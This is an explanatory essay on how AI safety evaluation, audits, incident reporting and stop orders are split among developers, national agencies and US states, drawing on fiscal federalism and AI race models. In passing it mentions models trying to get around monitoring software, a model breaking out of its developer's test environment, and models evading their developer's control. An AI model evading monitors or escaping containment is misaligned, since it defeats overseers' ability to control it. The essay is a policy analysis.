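# Dividing AI safety functions among developers, national bodies and subnational governments under competition

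## The safety functions, the actors and the kinds of competition

Keeping the most capable AI systems safe takes several separate jobs, and lawmakers have only begun to settle who should do each one. After a company trains a new model, someone has to test it for dangerous abilities, and someone has to decide whether the company may release it and whether to withdraw it if problems appear later. If the model misbehaves, people outside the company may need to know within hours. As of December 2026, companies in the United States do most of this work themselves. A federal institute works with some of them by agreement. California's disclosure rules are in force, and those of New York and Illinois take effect on January 1, 2027. The European Union and China divide the jobs differently.

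Frontier models are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time. The company that trains such a model is its developer, as distinct from the hospital or bank that uses it. US statutes and bills set a more precise threshold, covering models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Training compute is only a rough measure of danger. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, pointed out that the Chinese company DeepSeek's models fell below the threshold at the time, although US government tests had found them far easier to hijack than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

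### The functions

Evaluation means testing a model to learn what it can do, how it behaves and whether its safeguards hold. An evaluator might check whether a model gives a novice real help with a biological weapon, or whether it tries to get around the software that monitors it. Someone must then decide how to act on the results.

That decision needs a deployment threshold, a stated level of capability or risk at which a developer may not release or use a model without further safeguards. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a large developer to set its own thresholds and describe them in a frontier AI framework, a published document on how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. A stop order is stronger. It is a government command to suspend or restrict a model, even if the developer's framework allows its release or use.

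An audit is an outsider's check of whether a developer follows its framework or the law. The auditor works mainly from records and internal controls and need not test the model, so a developer can pass by following a weak framework. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill still before Congress, would add independent verification organizations, private bodies licensed by the government to assess a developer's risk management. They would judge whether the precautions themselves are adequate, which the bill defines as a model's expected benefits outweighing its catastrophic risk.

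Incident reporting means telling a public authority that something has gone wrong, and response means acting on the report. Statutes require reports only of a "critical safety incident", which they define differently. In New York, the theft of model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) or loss of control counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. The FRONTIER Act drops this condition. A model that breaks out of its developer's test environment without injuring anyone could therefore be a reportable incident under the bill but not in New York. In Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Rep. Erin Houchin, one of the bill's sponsors, cited a breakout from that same week.

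All of these jobs depend on capacity building, which means hiring people who understand the models, paying for computing power, and getting access to the systems. A legislature can assign a job long before anyone is able to do it. New York's governor first signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, but the office that will run it didn't get its first full-time employee until September 2026, according to Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*.

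Safety functions can be divided among several bodies, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* does this within a single statute. The developer sets its own thresholds, and a third party with no financial interest in the developer audits its compliance every year. Incident reports go to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general, and only the attorney general can sue for penalties over a breach of the safety duties. These functions still depend on one another, because an auditor needs a framework to check against and an official needs evaluation results to judge whether to order a model off the market.

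### The actors

Developers have the models, the test results and many of the specialists. They also started many of the practices that statutes now require. In the opening findings of New York's RAISE Act, legislators credited the major developers with making published frameworks an industry norm, but complained that not all of them disclose enough.

Private auditing of frontier developers is barely a profession yet. Latham & Watkins warned clients in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) that financial auditors may lack AI safety expertise, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or the independence the Illinois law requires. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for licensed verification, is more hopeful. It expects competing verifiers to improve their methods as the technology changes, with the government revoking the license of any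 whose work proves unreliable.

A national body is an agency or institute of a national government. The US has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the Commerce Department, and Britain has its AI Security Institute. The EU's nearest equivalent is its AI Office. CAISI was already working with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on a voluntary basis in June 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). An executive order that month set up a voluntary government review process for new frontier models.

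Subnational governments are states, provinces and cities. The US states with frontier laws have assigned them to different kinds of agencies. California and Illinois chose their emergency management agencies, while New York created an Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust inside its Department of Financial Services. In November 2026 New York also launched a testing program at Binghamton University, which will help that office review companies' frameworks. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* noted that the researchers can study only what companies disclose publicly. Cities have little role. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* found that California and Illinois bar local governments from making their own rules in this field, while New York's act does not address this.

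### Three rivalries

Developers compete with one another for customers, investors and staff, and an early release can be very valuable in that competition. Testing takes time, and safeguards can make a product less useful. A developer that delays a release to test more thoroughly bears the losses from the delay, while most of the people it protects are not its customers. Whether this pressure reduces safety work is an empirical question, and rivalry can also increase it if buyers prefer the safer product.

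Rivalry between states is a form of regulatory competition, in which governments change their rules to attract or keep businesses, or in response to one another's rules. It need not be a race to be lenient. New York rewrote its law in March 2026 to track California's closely (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). That alignment was already agreed when the governor signed the original act, and the industry group Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed it as a way to reduce "patchwork policy". But it narrowed the law's coverage. Singer and Phillips-Robins had observed that California set a much higher bar for a reportable incident than New York's earlier proposal, and the rewritten New York law requires death or injury in the cases described above. Illinois copied the other two states and then added an audit.

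These choices affect people outside the state that makes them. A spillover is a benefit or harm that one jurisdiction's decision causes for people elsewhere. For example, a model regulated in one place can help someone carry out a cyberattack that does damage far away.

Nations compete for economic and military advantage. Obernolte, a California Republican, presented the FRONTIER Act as a way to protect the public and keep the United States the global leader in AI. The rivalry is plainer in trade policy. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a Commerce Department rule of November 16 aimed at Chinese developers that had been renting computing power on restricted chips through data centers abroad. A national law can bind every developer in a country and settle differences among that country's states. Nations have no such authority above them, so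 they would have to reach an agreement.

### Preemption, floors and ceilings

Preemption occurs when a national law displaces state law on the same matter. A national rule that sets a floor displaces only weaker state rules, while one that sets a ceiling displaces stricter ones too. Suppose Congress required an audit of each large developer every two years. Illinois could keep its annual audit under a floor but would lose it under a ceiling. The main dispute over federal AI legislation is whether Congress should set a floor or a ceiling.

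### What the three state laws share

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Illinois act, SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, takes effect the same day, but its framework and audit duties do not begin until January 1, 2028.

The three laws follow one template. Each covers models above 10²⁶ operations and puts its heaviest duties on large developers, meaning those with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year. Each defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have done one of a few things in that incident:

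- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Large developers must publish a framework and follow it. All frontier developers must publish a transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents to a state agency. Breaches carry civil penalties of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for later violations in New York and Illinois. Reporting deadlines differ by state, and only Illinois requires an outside audit.

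A developer cannot avoid these laws by moving its headquarters. New York's act, for example, applies to any frontier model that operates even partly in the state. Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states hold about 20% of the US population and about 40% of the country's AI market, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). The market figure comes from the laws' supporters, but it is plausible that the states' share of the market exceeds their share of the population. A developer that wants to sell nationally must comply in all three states, and it would gain little by writing a separate framework for the other 47. Davis Wright Tremaine therefore calls the shared template a de facto national standard.

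### Who does each job in December 2026

The EU has centralized the supervision of models. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers of such models must evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Only the European Commission, acting through the AI Office, can enforce these duties. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to test models itself and impose fines. Member states supervise many of the products that businesses build on the models.

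China regulates services offered to the public more than it regulates models. Under its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, a provider whose service could shape public opinion must complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China. Provincial cyberspace offices receive the applications and conduct the first review. They also register services that merely build on a model already on file. Much of the assessment concerns prohibited content, so it only partly covers the catastrophic risks addressed in the American statutes.

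| Function | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Developer; CAISI by voluntary agreement; New York's new center | Developer, by law; AI Office may also test | Provider or a hired assessor; cyberspace offices review |
| Thresholds and stopping a model | Developer; the state laws contain no safety stop order | Developer sets thresholds; Commission can request restriction or withdrawal, backed by fines | Cyberspace authorities control filing and can suspend a service |
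| Audit | No state duty until Illinois's begins in 2028 | No general audit duty; a voluntary code calls for outside evaluators | No separate audit of a frontier framework |
| Incident reports go to | California's Office of Emergency Services; New York and Illinois agencies from January 2027 | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Authorities, chiefly about illegal content |
| Capacity | CAISI and small state offices | AI Office and a scientific panel | National and provincial cyberspace offices; research institutes |

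### The FRONTIER Act

The federal bill, H.R. 9925, would move most of these jobs to the national level. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for frameworks, license the verification organizations and receive incident reports. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and to enforce the law.

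The bill sorts developers into three tiers by their revenue and AI spending over the preceding 36 months. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Test | Duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10²⁶ operations | Transparency reports, incident reports |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Framework, annual compliance audit, registration |
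| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Ongoing assessment by an independent verification organization |

Because the federal bill considers spending as well as revenue, it counts some companies as large developers that the states do not. For example, a company that has trained a frontier model, spent $2 billion on AI development and earned $100 million over three years would be a large developer under the bill, but not in California, New York or Illinois, because its annual revenue is far below $500 million.

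Obernolte and Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill on July 23, 2026, and the House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee. As introduced, it would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. On November 19 Trahan released an outline that would instead make the federal requirements a floor, which states could exceed. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported ten days later that she had not released the full text. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without him. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a Congress where Democrats control both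 chambers.

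## Choosing a test for where a function belongs

The disagreement between Obernolte and Trahan over a federal floor is a new case of a problem every federation faces, which is deciding which jobs go to the national government and which to its states or provinces. Economists study this problem as fiscal federalism, a field Wallace Oates shaped with his 1972 book, *Fiscal Federalism*. Most of the theory concerns spending on things like schools and parks, but Oates (2002), in *Assignment of Responsibilities and Fiscal Federalism*, included regulatory powers among the responsibilities that governments have to assign to the right level.

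### The case for starting low

Oates's decentralization theorem compares two arrangements. In one, each local government chooses its own level of a service. In the other, a central government provides the same level everywhere. The theorem holds that local choice does at least as well, and that it does better wherever people in different places want different things. It needs three conditions:

- the benefits stay inside the place that provides the service;
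- the service costs the same whichever government provides it;
- the central government cannot vary the level from place to place.

It also takes for granted that local governments act in the interest of their residents.

Oates gave two reasons why the third condition usually holds, even though a national agency could in principle treat each region differently. A central agency has trouble finding out what people want in each place, and even if it knew, it would face strong political pressure to treat everyone alike. He advised giving each job to the lowest level of government whose territory covers both the benefits and the costs.

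Some evidence suggests that local control fits services to what residents want. *Fiscal Federalism in the Twenty-First Century* (Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart, 2024) describes two reforms. Bolivia gave its localities larger grants and more say over investment, and investment then followed local demand more closely. Norway stopped dictating how localities should split a fixed grant among services, and spending began to respond to local conditions. Both reforms concerned spending, so they are only indirect evidence about safety rules.

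### Two regions and one rule

Spillovers break the first condition, and a small example shows how much that matters. Two regions must each decide how strict to be about some AI risk. Call the strictness of region 1 s₁ and that of region 2 s₂. Region 1 values strictness at a₁ = 2 and region 2 at a₂ = 6. Each region also gets a share k of the benefit from the other's strictness. If k is 0, a region's rules protect only its own people, and if k is 1, they protect the neighbors just as well. Strictness gets more expensive as it rises. Region i, with region j as its neighbor, gains

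aᵢ(sᵢ + k·sⱼ) − sᵢ²/2

A region acting alone considers only its own gain. It gains aᵢ and loses sᵢ from one more unit of strictness, so it stops where the two are equal. Region 1 settles at 2 and region 2 at 6, whatever k is. But each unit of region 1's strictness is also worth 6k to region 2, so the best level for the pair is 2 + 6k in region 1. By the same reasoning, it is 6 + 2k in region 2. Region 1 therefore falls short by 6k and region 2 by 2k. In this setup, a shortfall of d loses d²/2, so the total loss from acting alone is (36k² + 4k²)/2, or 20k², compared with the best outcome.

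If a national body sets one level for both regions, its best choice is the midpoint, 4 + 4k, which is too strict for region 1 and too lax for region 2 by the same amount, 2(1 − k). The loss is 4(1 − k)². This is smaller than the 20k² lost when each region sets its own level if k is above about 0.31.

The national body could also set a floor and let either region go further. The table compares the three arrangements.

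| Spillover k | Best possible total gain | Loss if each region acts alone | Loss under the best single rule | Loss under the best floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 22.6 | 0.2 | 3.2 | 0.02 |
| 0.31 | 29.4 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 37 | 5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 57.8 | 16.2 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 64 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

The threshold depends on how much the regions differ. It falls to about 0.20 with values of 3 and 5 instead of 2 and 6, and rises to about 0.38 with values of 1 and 7. It cannot exceed 0.41 in this model, even if one region places no value on strictness.

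Region 1 has good reason to resist the single rule, because it gains nothing under that rule for any value of k and would gain 2 + 12k by acting alone. So the two regions are unlikely to agree on the rule that is best for the pair unless region 2 pays region 1 to accept it. Agrawal and colleagues discuss models in which jurisdictions make such payments voluntarily, without a central government, but they regard these models as exceptions.

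A national government can also leave the decision with the regions and pay part of the cost. If it should cover a fraction m of total spending, it must add m/(1 − m) dollars for each dollar a region spends. At k = 1 in the example, region 1 would need three national dollars for each one it spends. Agrawal and colleagues note that for some services the matching rate that would correct the spillover is infinite, and the national government then has to take over the service.

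### Where AI risks fall on the scale

For catastrophic risk, k is near 1, because the same frontier model serves customers everywhere and the damage can occur far from both the developer and the regulator. If a California rule leads a developer to fix a dangerous model before release, it protects people in Ohio about as much as it protects people in California.

Many uses of AI are close to 0. When a school district buys software to grade essays, or a police department adopts face recognition, most of the people who gain or suffer live there. A neighboring state gains little from rules on the purchase and may want different ones. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, cite a count of 107 state AI laws in 2024, most of them narrow. Twenty-two states acted against AI-generated sexual imagery of children or of people who had not consented, and 17 acted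 against undisclosed or deceptive use of AI in political advertising. Fu and Phillips-Robins conclude that the case for federal rules is strongest in model development, where a few companies with very high fixed costs sell much the same product nationwide, and that states are better placed in fields such as housing and insurance, where they already know the local market.

Some cases have to be split into separate functions before the test can be applied. A biased hiring tool harms applicants locally, but the fault may lie in a model that thousands of employers share. Repairing the model helps people everywhere, while rules on how a local employer may use the tool mostly help people nearby. These two functions can go to different governments.

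Nobody can measure k precisely, but the clearest cases don't require precision. An official who is confident that most of the benefit crosses the border can conclude that k is well above 0.31. A harder problem is that catastrophic risks also cross national borders, so a national government that counts only its own citizens will be too lax for the same reason that region 1 was. Oates's advice would assign these functions to a body covering every country at risk, but no such body has the authority. The national level is therefore the best one available for these functions, though not necessarily the right one.

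### Who chooses the national rule

So far the national body has treated both regions fairly. In 2003 the economists Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate modeled what happens when a legislature makes the choice. They dropped Oates's assumption of uniformity, so the center may provide a different level in each district, funded by taxes that everyone pays. The result depends on how the districts' representatives behave.

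In one version, a representative chosen at random has control. If benefits spill over fully, that representative provides equally for both districts, because home voters benefit equally wherever the money is spent. With smaller spillovers the home district gets more, and with none the other district gets nothing. In another version, the representatives cooperate to maximize their joint gain. Voters then have an incentive to elect someone whose tastes differ from their own. When spillovers are small, for example, they may elect someone who favors more spending than they otherwise would, because taxpayers elsewhere share the cost.

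Oates's finding that local choice is better for small spillovers and central choice is better for large ones still holds, but for a different reason. The center does badly because the people who run it are in conflict, which can happen even if both districts want the same thing. When the districts differ and a single representative has control, the spillover has to be larger than in the standard account before central provision is better, according to Simpson's (2020) lecture slides on the model, *Centralized versus Decentralized Provision of Local Public Goods*.

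A cruder version of the idea fits the two-region example if one region chooses the single rule for both. Region 2 would pick 6(1 + k) and region 1 would pick 2(1 + k), and either choice yields 8 + 8k² less than the best outcome. The single rule then beats regional choice only when k is above about 0.82. Even at k = 1, the two regions together gain 48, slightly more than the 44 they get by acting alone and far below the possible 64. An industry or a party faction could equally be in control instead of a region.

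A national law can do even worse if it removes the regions' rules and puts nothing in their place, because strictness and the total gain are then both zero. According to *AI Federalism* (Bullock, 2025), the moratorium that the House passed in May 2025 would have had roughly this effect on state laws aimed at AI. High spillover is therefore a good argument for a national rule, but it does not justify a national ban on state rules before Congress has written its own.

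### Who pays for strictness

The floor does very well in the table, partly because each region in the example bears the full burden of its own strictness. But frontier developers work in a few places and sell everywhere, so the people who benefit from a state's rule are often not the ones who bear its burden.

A safety measure that costs developers $100 million and avoids $500 million of harm across the country would produce a net national gain of $400 million. But a state with 12% of the population and all of the developers would reject it, because the state would bear the whole $100 million cost and receive only $60 million of the benefit. A measure that costs $100 million and avoids only $80 million of harm would produce a net national loss of $20 million. A state with 12% of the population and no developers would still adopt it, because the state would receive $9.6 million of benefit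 at no cost.

A state that reasons this way acts when its share of the benefit, in dollars, exceeds its share of the cost. The state with all the developers will act only if the national benefit is more than eight times the cost, while any benefit is enough for the state with none. If each state bore 12% of the cost, both would decide correctly, accepting the first measure ($60 million in benefit against $12 million in cost) and rejecting the second ($9.6 million against $12 million). Oates made a related point about local budgets, arguing that a government weighs a program properly only if its own residents pay for it.

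The states' record fits this only loosely. California has about 12% of the US population and is home to most of the leading developers, but it passed the first frontier law. That law mainly requires disclosure, which is cheap, and the governor had vetoed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Developers' shareholders and customers also live all over the country, so California bears well below 100% of the cost. Illinois, where no leading developer has its headquarters, went further and required an annual audit. Whether the audit is worth its cost is a separate question, and three states are too few to establish a pattern. The example also leaves out regulatory competition between states.

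A floor corrects the first error, because Congress can require the measure that the developers' home state declined. It doesn't correct the second, because the other state can still go further at outsiders' expense. A ceiling prevents the second error but locks in the first if Congress sets it too low. It therefore matters a good deal which error is more likely. For catastrophic risks, the first error usually involves larger sums.

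### Subsidiarity

The European Union has written a version of Oates's advice into its treaties. Under the principle of subsidiarity, in Article 5(3) of the Treaty on European Union, the Union may act in an area it shares with its member states only if they cannot sufficiently achieve the objective themselves and the Union can achieve it better because of the "scale or effects" of the proposed action. The rule usefully requires whoever wants to move a function to a higher level to justify the move.

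In practice, subsidiarity constrains lawmakers very little. National parliaments can object to a draft law, and if a third of their votes support the objection, the institution that proposed the draft must review it. According to the European Parliament's *The principle of subsidiarity*, parliaments have triggered this procedure three times. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, withdrew one proposal, though it denied that the proposal breached subsidiarity, and kept the other two. As of a 2021 Parliament working paper, the EU's Court of Justice had never struck down a measure for breaching the principle. Agrawal and colleagues describe subsidiarity as mainly a legal and political idea that may not yield a clear assignment on economic criteria.

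The AI Act illustrates the problem. It justifies acting at EU level in a single sentence, in the European Commission's *Recital 176*. That sentence covers the internal market, health, safety, fundamental rights and innovation, and mostly repeats the treaty's wording. It does not separate the act's functions or give a reason why each one needs action at EU level.

The *EU AI Act* divides work more carefully than it justifies the division. Only the Commission can supervise general-purpose models, but Article 88 lets national market authorities ask it to do so when their own work requires it. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, later amendments gave the AI Office more enforcement work but left law enforcement, border management, the courts and financial institutions to national authorities. This is close to the division the spillover test would support,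 with shared models supervised centrally and many particular uses supervised closer to the people they affect.

### Companies as the lowest level

Theories of federalism compare governments. In AI safety, the developer is a level below the smallest government, because it can test, restrain or withdraw its own model. Oates favored local government partly because it knows more than the center does. By that reasoning, the developer should be the first choice for safety functions, because it has the weights, the training records, the unpublished test results and the engineers who built the system.

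But a developer answers mainly to its owners, while a local government, at least in Oates's account, answers to the people who receive the service. In the cost example, a developer that pays the full $100 million for the first measure will adopt it on its own only if it expects to bear more than a fifth of the $500 million of harm, through lawsuits or lost customers. In a catastrophe, the developer may bear a much smaller share of the harm, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth. A company worth $50 billion that contributed to $1 trillion of damage would bear at most 5% of it.

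The developer also produces much of the evidence about its own model. If it chooses and runs the test, sets the passing mark and decides on release, each choice can tilt the result a little in favor of release. This can happen without anyone lying, because staff may sincerely believe that a borderline result is fine. An outside government may be free of this conflict of interest but still know too little to judge.

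A sensible division separates producing information from judging it. The developer can do work that needs close knowledge of the model, under a duty to keep and share the results. Someone who does not profit from the release should be able to check those results, and where the possible harm is large, a body that answers to the people at risk should make the final decision. The developer can both produce and judge the information about lesser faults, such as a model that writes poor code, because customers notice these quickly and switch to competitors.

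### Six questions for any function

Each of the theory's assumptions can fail, and the ways in which they fail suggest what to ask about a particular job.

1. **Who bears the harm if the job goes badly?** The final say should go to a body whose territory takes in most of those people and also most of those who pay for the precaution. For a locally used product that may be a city or state. For catastrophic risk it is at least a national body.

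2. **Who has the information?** If only the developer can see what matters, it has to do part of the work, or someone has to compel it to share. If the facts are local, such as how a hospital uses a diagnostic tool, a state may know more than either the developer or a national agency.

3. **How scarce is the skill?** Oates's theorem assumes that a job costs the same at either level, and this fails when few people can do it. Fu and Phillips-Robins expect federal agencies to recruit AI specialists far more easily than states can. Small governments can also pool their efforts. France requires its towns to join intermunicipal bodies for services that are cheaper to run at scale, though a study that Agrawal and colleagues cite found that the new bodies raised the average local tax bill by 35%.

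4. **What do people learn from variety?** Oates pointed to American policies that began in a few states and became national after they worked. Variety is worth most when nobody knows the best method and a failed experiment does limited damage that others can see. It is worth less if the states copy one another, as they largely have with frontier laws, or if one failure could be a catastrophe.

5. **Who profits from doing it badly?** A developer may gain from an easy test and an auditor from a satisfied client. Officials have interests too. A governor may want to keep an employer, and a national agency that promotes an industry may be slow to restrain it. Whoever profits can still do the work, but should not be the only one to judge it.

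6. **How fast must it be done?** If a model is attacking someone's network, the people who can shut it off have to act in minutes. A review that takes months can go to a body farther away.

The answers will often conflict. It helps to use the questions about harm and profit to decide who has authority, and those about information, skill and speed to decide who carries out the work. For example, a developer might be the right one to shut off a misbehaving model but might not be the right one to decide alone when to turn it back on. The question about variety helps determine how uniform the rules should be, and for how long.

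### Can anyone settle the division in advance?

Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, thinks that no simple formula can tell lawmakers whether a regulatory task belongs to the states, the federal government, both or neither. He argues mostly from history. When electricity first reached American homes in the 1880s, it was direct current from plants within a few miles, and cities did most of the regulating. States began to take over in 1907. Alternating current let power travel much farther, and in 1935 Congress gave a federal commission authority over interstate transmission and wholesale sales, leaving retail sales to the states. A lawmaker in the 1880s could not have designed that division. Bullock also cites airport noise, which matters both to interstate travel and to the people under the flight path. Nobody could have sensibly assigned its regulation before large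 airports and jet engines existed.

He concludes that Congress should divide authority over AI in steps. After deciding on its own policy, it should displace only narrow and well-understood kinds of state law, each for no more than about two years. He argues that even three years may be too long, because the public had never seen ChatGPT three years before he wrote.

Bullock is right about any attempt to allocate the whole field for a decade, because nobody knows all the functions that AI safety will need. The six questions don't avoid this problem, because people can only answer them with the facts they have at the time. Oates also offered only rough guidelines and noted that a service one country treats as local may be national in another.

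The history of electricity regulation is still compatible with the test. When power could travel only a few miles, the effects of regulating it were local. As transmission improved, more of those effects spilled over into other jurisdictions, and authority moved to higher levels of government, roughly in line with the theory. Bullock's own rule of thumb favors states on local matters of health and safety and the federal government on interstate commerce and national security. By that rule, he judges that frontier AI development would ideally be mainly a federal matter. He disagrees with the economists less about where that job belongs today than about how firmly to fix the assignment.

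His method relies on trial and error, which works if the errors are survivable, as they generally were with power lines and airport noise. But a catastrophic failure during the trial period might leave no chance to try again. For such risks, there is a case for assigning the function provisionally at an early stage, even on poor information, and correcting the assignment later.

Some of the six answers will also change faster than others. An assignment that rests on who bears the harm can be fairly durable, because a pandemic will cross state lines in ten years just as it would now. Skill can change sooner, and New York's new oversight office may be far more capable in two years, or may have lost its best people to industry. If lawmakers give a job to one level because only that level has the experts, they should set a date to review the assignment.

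## Estimating what rivalry between companies does to safety work

Developers know their own models best, so any division of safety work will leave a large share of it with them. How well they do it depends partly on how hard they compete. Evidence on this comes mostly from economic models, but also from a few experiments, a precedent in nuclear power and the developers' own statements.

### A game with two developers

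Suppose two developers are about to release similar models and are competing for $100 billion in profit. If both test fully, or both cut testing short, they release at the same time and split the profit evenly. If only one cuts testing short, it releases first and takes $70 billion. Each developer that cuts testing short also adds 10 percentage points to the chance of an accident that leaves both with nothing. Their expected profits, in billions of dollars, are as follows.

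| | B tests fully | B cuts testing |
|---|---|---|
| A tests fully | A 50, B 50 | A 27, B 63 |
| A cuts testing | A 63, B 27 | A 40, B 40 |

Each company expects to earn more by cutting testing, whatever the other does. Cutting brings in 63 instead of 50 if the rival tests, and 40 instead of 27 if the rival also cuts. So both cut and expect 40 each, although they would have expected 50 each if both had tested. If the accident also causes $1 trillion of damage to outsiders, the outsiders' expected loss is $200 billion, ten times the developers' combined loss.

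This race would end if each cut in testing added more than about 29 percentage points to the chance of an accident, because testing would then pay better for both companies. A penalty of more than $13 billion for cutting tests would have the same effect, whether it came as a fine or as lost sales. The penalty has to follow from the cut itself, because an accident already takes everything both companies have, so the threat of a lawsuit afterward would not deter them further.

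### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of such a race, in which any number n of teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

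The number µ is the weight of skill relative to caution. Skipping every precaution raises a team's score by only 1, so doing so rarely changes who wins when µ is large. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the level of enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

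Take the case where no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth s·e more than losing. But the team also has a 1/n chance of winning with a system that is now less safe, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance at

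s = µ/(en)

The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. When each team knows only its own capability, the weaker teams take more risks. When everyone's capability is public, the leader is only as careful as its lead allows. It chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team, up to a maximum of 1. The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams (n) | Enmity (e) | Weight of skill (µ) | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | All is public |
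|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The risk always falls when teams feel less enmity (e) or when skill matters more relative to risk-taking (µ). Adding teams usually raises the risk, but can lower it when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, because the winner among many teams is unlikely to be a weak one that took more risks. In that case, with µ = 4 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%. The risk is always lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, which surprised Armstrong and his coauthors.

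The percentages depend on assuming a single race with one winner, in which each team chooses once. Real developers release a new model every few months and can respond to one another. The qualitative findings are more useful than the percentages, especially the finding that a close race is more dangerous than one with a clear leader.

### When rivals slow down and when they don't

In later models, companies choose their speed. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three developers moving from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When the developers race, they put half of their computing power into making their AI more capable and make the transition in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that served their joint interest would lengthen the transition to 69 months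 and cut the risk to 4.1%.

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from another group's scenario, so the model is not evidence that racing is this dangerous. The common rule is also extreme, because by Gan's formula for arrival dates, taking 69 months means spending less than 0.1% of computing power on capability research, which is close to a halt. The comparisons between policies are more informative. If only one developer adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow only partway, and the industry gets much less than the full benefit. If the race goes on, making every developer spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, up from 5%, lowers the risk only to about 54%.

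Self-interested companies can sometimes restrain themselves. In the model of Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms choose how fast to advance while safety research improves at a fixed rate. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle, both are exposed to a disaster that would end their profits. Two tied firms do better by keeping pace with safety research than by racing together if

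h ≥ (1 − g)·b

Here h is the effective rate of disaster from racing, g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of top development speed, and b is the rate at which profits grow when both firms race. If racing raises profits by 10% a year and safety research moves at half of top speed, the rate of disaster has to reach 5% a year. At low risk the firms race. At intermediate risk either racing or restraint can be an equilibrium, so the outcome depends largely on what each firm expects the other to do. At high risk restraint is the only equilibrium.

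*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker conclusion. A catastrophe hurts both rivals whichever of them causes it, so in that model the harm doesn't affect a company's choice between moving first and moving second. The disagreement is about what a company gains by waiting. It gains nothing if its rival will build the dangerous system anyway. Both are safer if the rival slows down too, but each needs a way to check that the other has slowed down.

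Fudenberg and Koh found that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress until they release a product, because a firm can build a large lead before its rival reacts. The firms in their model watch and respond to each other over time, as real developers do, while the teams in the 2013 model, where ignorance is safest, choose only once. For companies that interact repeatedly, the case for openness about unreleased models is therefore stronger than the case for ignorance.

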